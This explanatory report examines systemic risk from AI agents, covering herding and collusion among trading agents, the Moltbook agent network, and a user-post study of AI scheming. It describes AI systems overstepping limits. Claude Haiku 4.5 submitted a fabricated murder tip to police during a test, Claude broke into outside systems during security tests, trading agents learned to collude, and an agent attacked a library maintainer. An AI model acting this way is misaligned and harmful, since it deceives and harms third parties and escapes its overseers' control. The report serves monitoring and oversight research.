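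Concentration did matter when a provider misjudged the whole market. After Kohli made the dominant provider's model too pessimistic for five days, the market fell 1.05%. The same fault in one of ten equal providers caused a fall of 0.19%. The finding that diversity doesn't help therefore depends on agents disagreeing mainly about which shares to hold. More providers could help if real models also shared opinions about when to leave the stock market, but they would help less if capable models all tended to reach the same opinion.

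### A fragility index

A supervisor can't see the agents' views or rules, so Kohli proposes an index that needs only market data and the agents' total trades:

fragility = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1 − κ).

Here σ is the market's daily volatility and q is the typical size of the agents' net daily trading, as a share of all trading. Y measures how strongly orders move prices. With Y at 1, volatility at 1% and q at 4%, the index is 20 before any feedback. If q rises to 16%, the index doubles to 40.

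The last term, κ, measures feedback. Suppose prices fall by 2% and agents respond by selling enough to cause another 1% fall, then 0.5%, and so on. Each fall is half the size of the one before, so κ is 0.5 and the total fall is 2% / (1 − 0.5), or 4%. At a κ of 0.95, the total would be 40%.

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies with widely varying settings, using the first two and a half years of each to predict its worst falls in the next two and a half. In economies held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in those falls, while the agents' share of the market explained 23% and provider concentration explained none. The index's feedback term added nothing because feedback was weak in almost all these economies, so the test provides little evidence about the runaway selling that a supervisor would fear most. The average error was 0.39 percentage points,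 when a typical fall was only 0.87. Prices in the simulated economies also follow the formula that the index assumes, and prices in a real market might not.

### Measuring without pooling client data

The index requires the total trades of agents on many platforms, and those platforms can't simply hand over their clients' records. Secure aggregation lets them reveal only the total. Suppose agents on platform A bought a net 120 shares and those on platform B sold a net 50. The platforms agree on a secret random number, say 1,000. A adds it to its figure and reports 1,120, while B subtracts it and reports −1,050. The regulator adds the two reports and gets the correct total, 70, without learning either platform's figure.

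A little random noise then hides whether any one client took part. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the noise changed the estimated number of independent decision-makers by 0.2%. But when the total was used to trigger a limit on agents' trading, the same noise made the limit come into force on 23 more days in every 100, and the limit reduced the worst falls by 24% instead of 41%. With a million clients or more, the noise made no real difference.

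Nobody has tried this with real clients, and the best available data are much cruder. *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses American filings to compare advisers who disclose that they use AI with those who don't. Returns on funds run by the disclosing advisers did not clearly move together more than returns on the other funds. Their sales overlapped slightly more in periods of market stress, but the estimates were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

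The labels were also unreliable, as a second language model that sorted the same disclosures agreed only weakly with the first (a kappa of 0.34). Disclosing AI use also doesn't show whether an adviser uses it to pick shares or to summarise meetings. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI hasn't made funds more alike. Meng and Chen say a direct test would need records of when each firm began using AI, which model it used, what decisions the model affected and how often people overruled it.

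### Speculators that learn to move together

Agents may also act alike because they have learned that doing so is profitable. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that have private information about a share and learn by trial and error. As in the simulations of pricing software, the traders learned to collude, which raised their profits.

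Goldstein (2026), in slides for a European Central Bank forum, describes two ways this can happen. In the first, price movements trigger a change in how the programs trade. For instance, they might all trade cautiously until the price suggests that one of them has started trading aggressively, then all trade aggressively for a while to make that unprofitable. In the second, which occurs when prices are very noisy, a program stops trading aggressively after some bad luck and never learns that it would have been profitable. Goldstein calls the first "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Both make the market less liquid and its prices less informative about what shares are worth.

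*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a newer paper by the same team, studies trading programs that plan ahead and adds investors who buy because prices are rising. Knowledge at Wharton describes the work in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). Suppose a share is worth €100. The programs buy together and push the price to €105, these investors' buying raises it to €120, and the programs sell together at a profit. The price then falls back sharply.

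This result is theoretical, and the model leaves out the rivals and regulators that real programs would face. But it describes a danger that supervisors could miss by counting providers, because the programs only need to learn the same profitable habit, and they might do so even if different companies built them. Supervisors would have to look for groups of traders that repeatedly buy into a rising price and then sell at the same time.

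### Is there a general alarm before a tipping point?

All these methods require some knowledge of what the agents are doing. A simpler method might come from the study of lakes and climates, which can change abruptly when they pass a tipping point. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) explains that such systems often recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach it, an effect called critical slowing down. If markets behaved the same way, prices alone could provide a warning.

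Suppose a fraction *a* of each day's deviation from normal survives to the next day, when a new random shock arrives:

tomorrow's deviation = *a* × today's deviation + new shock.

If *a* is 0.5, a shock of 10 shrinks to 0.3 in five days. If *a* is 0.9, 5.9 of it is left. When the variance V has settled down, it must be the same from one day to the next, so V = *a*²V + s², where s² is the variance of the new shocks. Therefore

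V = s² / (1 − *a*²).

As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, V grows from 1.33s² to 5.26s², about fourfold. The correlation between one day's deviation and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, equals *a*, so it rises too.

Variance would also grow fourfold if *a* stayed at 0.5 and the shocks doubled in size. An analyst who watches only variance can't tell whether a market is losing its ability to recover or is just being hit by larger shocks.

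Stock market crashes seem to fit the second description better. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined the Dow Jones index before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. Variance rose strongly each time, but autocorrelation showed little or no trend. The paper also found no critical slowing down in four other American and European indices before the crashes it tested.

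Rising variance might still be a useful warning sign, but it often gave false alarms. In 115 years of Dow Jones data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which variance rose very strongly, and only nine of them came before a crisis. Even some of those nine would have been hard to act on. One began in 1926, three years before the 1929 crash. Another began in December 1995 and lasted until after the dot-com crash of March 2000, so an investor who sold in December 1995 would have missed more than four years of a boom.

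Markets with automatic selling have a similar problem. On crypto exchanges, many people trade with borrowed money, and the exchange's software sells their holdings if the price falls too far. On 10 October 2025, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions this way within a few hours. In *Where does the criticality live?*, Garcia Seuma (2026) looked for warning signs before that event and six other bitcoin crashes.

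No measure of autocorrelation gave a warning before all seven events, and variance often rose whether or not a crash followed. Before the October crash, autocorrelation rose in measures of borrowing and order flow but not in the price. Before the August 2024 crash, the pattern was nearly the reverse. Autocorrelation in the price rose before five of the seven events. The other two followed sudden news about tariffs, which left no time for a gradual build-up.

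The balance between traders eager to buy and those eager to sell did become less variable before all six crashes for which data existed. In four of the six, the signal was stronger than in 95% of the 300 ordinary periods Garcia Seuma used for comparison. That is good evidence of a real pattern, but the signal would make a poor alarm. An exchange that checked every day and used that threshold would have about 18 false alarms a year. There are fewer than two major crashes a year, and the signal would detect two-thirds of them, so only about one alarm in 17 would be right.

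Other measures may do better. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* maps how European stock indices influence one another. The connections seemed to switch rapidly between tight clusters and looser arrangements before the markets shifted. This pattern needs testing on events that weren't used to find it, because the October 2025 pattern also looked convincing until Garcia Seuma tried it on another crash.

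Kohli's simulation suggests that a general alarm could also fail if it tracked volatility. The agents made sudden falls worse, but even when they managed 15% of the market, annual volatility was 19.7%, compared with 19.5% without them. Estimating how much selling a given fall would set off seems more practical than predicting which day prices will fall.

### What financial authorities monitor

Authorities collect little of the information such an estimate needs. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial regulators. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) describes a Board survey that received 28 responses, most of them from supervisors. A large majority of respondents gathered data on who uses AI, usually by surveying firms, but only a few gathered any on whether AI makes markets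 move together. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often.

The Financial Stability Board says that direct measures, such as stress tests or records of how AI models interact, are not yet available. It suggests proxies, including the number of institutions that use each popular model, how much freedom the models have to act, and statistical links between AI use and price movements. The number of institutions using each model is the easiest to collect, but in Kohli's simulations this kind of concentration was useless for predicting market-wide selling. Concentration would be more useful for judging the damage if one model gave bad advice or stopped working. Canadian regulators make a similar point with the IT outage of July 2024, which caused about $5.4 billion in losses, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to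 markets*.

Outages can also reveal how much traders depend on a model. The Financial Stability Board cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that links ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variability and trading costs. An outage can show that people trade differently without the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot had been leading them to make the same trades.

Central banks became more openly concerned in 2026. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, the Bank, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank are studying herding by AI agents. The work includes emergency switches that could limit or halt trading across a market.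 In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Jonathan Hall, a committee member, also warned that agents might collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

An emergency switch could limit the damage, but it works only once prices are falling. To act earlier, supervisors would need to know which orders come from AI agents, which models and risk rules those agents use, and how often people overrule them. Exchanges could start by requiring a label on every order an agent places, which would be enough to calculate the totals for Kohli's index.

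Supervisors could run a simple stress test even sooner by showing the most widely used agents the same falling market and alarming news, then recording how much each one sells. Repeating the test with different clients would show how much personal circumstances vary the response, a figure Kohli had to assume. Agents might behave differently in a real crisis, especially if they recognised the test. But if nearly all of them sold on the same simulated day, supervisors could ask firms to vary their risk rules before a crisis occurs.

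## Networks of AI agents: telling group behaviour from noise

Trading agents affect one another mainly through prices. Other AI agents read and answer one another's messages, so a group of them might start doing something that none would have done alone. Before concluding that this has happened, an observer has to rule out simpler explanations, such as that people told the agents what to do, or that the agents behave alike because they run on the same model, as in the simulated markets.

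Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, shows how hard it is to tell group behaviour from noise. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and begun inventing a private language. Li (2026) examined six such episodes in *The Moltbook Illusion* and found none that clearly began with an agent acting on its own.

### How many agents, and how many people

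Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. AI agents post, comment and vote in communities on particular topics, and people are supposed only to watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that people follow this rule and treats every participant as an AI agent.

The platform did little to enforce the rule. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found Moltbook's database unprotected. Wiz also worked out that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the unprotected database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the platform.

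Even the number of agents depends on what counts as one. Moltbook's homepage, reproduced in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), claims more than 2.8 million, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found only about 185,000 active ones.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, according to the homepage | over 2.8 million |
| Active agents | about 185,000 |
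| Agents in Li's fourteen days of data | 55,932 |
| Agents in Li's data with at least five posts | 9,838 |
| Human accounts behind the first 1.5 million agents | about 17,000 |

*The counts cover different periods.*

If 100 agents posted threats, they would be 0.004% of the registered agents but 1% of the agents with at least five posts in Li's data. One person could also own all 100.

### Judging autonomy by the clock

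Li used posting times to try to separate agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to check the site and decide whether to post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, which should disturb this rhythm.

The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours give 1.44. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% were classified as influenced by people, and the rest were unclear.

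After the security breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li used this as a test, expecting agents with closely involved owners to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

This is weaker support than it looks, because an owner who reconnects an agent quickly may then leave it to run by itself. The 36.9% figure is also hard to reconcile with the 54.8% above, unless the two cover different sets of agents.

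The shutdown can distort the measure too. Suppose an agent posted exactly every four hours for fourteen days, apart from one 44-hour gap. Its coefficient would be 1.02, so the method would class it as influenced by people. Anyone using this method needs to exclude the shutdown, or agents that posted both before and soon after it will look irregular, whoever was running them.

Agents can also change their posting rhythm without anyone prompting them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that changes to the platform's instructions altered how much agents posted, and that strict limits changed their behaviour overnight. In Li's data, the share of agents that looked autonomous rose from 9.2% at the peak before the shutdown to 47.9% in the burst of activity after it. People may have become less involved, but a change that large could also mean the measure is unstable.

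Li compared the timing with two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional language and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts. Neither was significantly related to the timing. This could be because each of the three signs captures a different kind of influence, as Li concludes, or because one or more of them measures nothing useful.

The estimate that people influenced more than half of the agents is therefore doubtful. There is better evidence that a few accounts distorted the picture of what the agents were saying. Four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in Li's data, often within a second of one another, so even a random sample of comments would have overrepresented them. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

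### What happened between the agents

Most exchanges were short. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment, and that agents hardly ever commented back. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that results like these could mean either that the agents were thinly imitating a human forum or that their social behaviour takes a form that measures designed for people don't capture.

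The best candidate for real group behaviour is the spread of hostility. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that early hostile posts in a thread were followed by significantly more conflict in later replies. The agents rarely escalated these quarrels and usually stopped responding. But some topics provoke hostility from the start, so the topic could explain both the early and the later hostility. Researchers could check by adding a hostile first reply to a randomly chosen half of a set of new threads and a neutral one to the rest.

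A larger experiment could test for group behaviour more generally. Researchers could run 20 separate copies of a small Moltbook, each with 1,000 agents and no human users, and count how many agents in each copy mention religion on a given day. If each agent has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the count will be between 11 and 29 in nearly every copy. If the underlying model is unusually likely to mention religion, the count might be about 60, but it would be similar in every copy. If agents pick up the subject from one another, the count might be in the hundreds in a few copies and almost zero in others, depending on what the first agents happened to write.

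Moltbook ran only once, so nobody can make this comparison with its data. Its shutdown was a natural experiment in how agents returned to the site, not in how they influenced one another. The controlled experiments on pricing agents studied interaction, but Lee and Park's simulated markets had only two or three sellers. Results from groups that small may not apply to a network of thousands.

### Three kinds of failure and the logs that would reveal them

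*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* divides group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. In conflict, their goals differ and they harm each other or people while pursuing them. In collusion, they cooperate when others need them to compete.

| Failure | Example | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
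| Miscoordination | Two agents at a hospital see that a medicine is running out, and each orders a full supply | Both agents' instructions, and what each knew when it ordered |
| Conflict | Two agents keep cancelling each other's bookings for the same operating theatre | A timed list of every change to the booking, with the agent that made it |
| Collusion | Two hauliers' agents stop bidding for each other's routes | All bids, and an estimate of what independent bidders would have offered |

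One agent's log is rarely enough to reveal a group's mistake. The two hospital agents' logs would each show a sensible order for a medicine that was running out, so someone would have to compare them to see the mistake.

Public posts usually omit the agents' instructions, which makes the type of failure hard to identify. Two agents insulting each other on Moltbook might have conflicting goals, or their owners might have told them to be rude. In a case outside Moltbook, an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after he rejected code it had submitted. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not explicitly called for an attack. Without them, outsiders could reasonably have suspected that a person was behind it.

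### Users' posts as an early record

The matplotlib case scored highest among the incidents that Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected from posts on X for *Scheming in the wild*. They were looking for "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as openly ignoring an instruction. People often post screenshots when a chatbot or agent does something strange, and researchers can collect them without a company's permission.

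The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model removed clearly irrelevant posts. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in the rest from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those describing the same incident.

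| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Passed the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

The total depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so requiring a 6 would have left 182. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts and found that Opus agreed with the consensus of two experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. But, like Anthropic's check of its chat classifier, this test was too small to rule out a large number of false alarms. If Opus wrongly gave 0.25% of irrelevant posts a score of 5 or more, those posts would make up about half of the 895.

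Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7. More talk about scheming therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole increase, which leaves a factor of about 2.9. People were also using agents more, and OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those months. If agent use tripled, that would account for the rest of the rise, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of total use to serve as a denominator.

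X users are also unrepresentative. Many work in technology, so their posts probably cover coding agents too often and agents in schools, hospitals and government offices too rarely. Employees may have to keep their transcripts confidential, and screenshots can be fake. Like other user reports, the posts miss subtle harm.

The method's main advantage is speed, since a post can appear within minutes, while an incident database may take weeks or months to add a case. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents they collected. Public posts therefore seem more useful for discovering new kinds of failure than for measuring how common failures are. They are less suited to detecting group failures, because each user usually sees only their own agent.

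### A false murder tip in the spam

Sometimes nobody sees what an agent has done. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a witness form on a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

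The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. If that date is right, the company had a record of the tip for 72 days before anyone there noticed it, and took another nine days to tell the police. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

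A log helped only if someone searched it for the right thing. Anthropic was already searching its logs that summer for a more serious problem, cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' computer systems during security tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), says that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while preparing material for outside evaluators, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

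Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. On 9 September, the company reported no other cases as serious as the four it knew about. The false tip was more than seven weeks old by then. If its transcript was among those searched, the review either missed it or classed it as less serious.

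An automatic alert for any form a test agent submitted to an outside website would probably have caught the tip the same day. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

The tip did little damage. But if agents from ten companies each sent one false tip to a different police force, each force would see one piece of spam and each company would have one odd line in its logs. Someone would need information from several forces or companies to recognise a pattern.

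### Watching the whole population

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making each agent safe is not enough, because interactions between agents can produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the individual agents. They imagine 100 fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with a full catch. Next time, more crews may ignore the warning. An inspector on one boat would see only that crew's choice, but a harbour office that counted the boats could see compliance fall from 90 to 80 to 60 and act before it collapsed.

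*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes post-release monitoring of groups of agents among the research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It reports the most agreement on credentials that identify which agent is acting. Tools for detecting harmful behaviour are less developed and mostly operate within individual systems.

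If each Moltbook agent had carried an identity credential linked to its owner, everyone could have seen immediately that about 17,000 accounts ran the 1.5 million agents. With a label on the Philadelphia tip, the police could have known which company to contact. But credentials would not show whether a person or an agent wrote a particular post, and Moltbook's breach let people post under the names of agents they didn't own. Some developers may also ignore the rules. Casper and Mindermann note that some popular agent systems already disregard robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid.

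Identifying agents also creates a privacy problem. If an agent used the same credential to book its owner's clinic appointment, apply for a job and write to a trade union, the recipients could combine their records and learn a great deal about the owner. Using a different credential for each website would prevent this, but would make it harder to see that one agent was causing trouble on many sites. A trusted issuer could keep the list that connects the credentials and consult it only in serious cases, though Moltbook shows the risk of protecting such a list badly.

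Near-miss reports would need less personal information. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare tracking minor misbehaviour to near-miss reporting in aviation. The Philadelphia tip was a near miss because detectives might have wasted time on it if the website had not marked it as spam. A short notice to other AI companies could have prompted them to check whether their own test agents were submitting forms. Current reporting laws probably would not have required such a notice, because nobody suffered serious harm.

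Companies have reasons to stay quiet about near misses. Anthropic published its case and got critical headlines, which a rival with a similar finding could have avoided by saying nothing. The Singapore Consensus argues that companies can often share safety research without losing much competitive advantage, but this argument applies less well to embarrassing mistakes. A voluntary scheme would probably receive the most reports from the most open companies and make them look the least safe. Confidential reporting, with only combined results published, would reduce that problem.

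Shared logs would provide the most information, but companies would probably resist them most. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the affected organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A pool of raw logs would contain many such details, along with trade secrets and users' private messages. It would also be expensive to search. If reviewing one transcript cost a cent, Anthropic's check of 9.2 million would have cost $92,000, which a large AI company could easily afford but a small one might not.

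Companies could instead share a brief record of each action, giving its time, its type, the model involved and whether a person's message or a timer triggered it. For rare or sensitive actions, they could share only totals, using the secure aggregation that Kohli proposes for trading agents. Test agents should have sent no forms to police websites, so a total of even one would have stood out, though these records would not have shown that the murder tip was false.

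The record of what triggered each action would also have been better evidence than the timing of posts of whether owners were directing their agents on Moltbook. It would still not settle every case, because an owner who wants an agent to found a religion can put that in its standing instructions, and the agent's actions would then be recorded as triggered by a timer.
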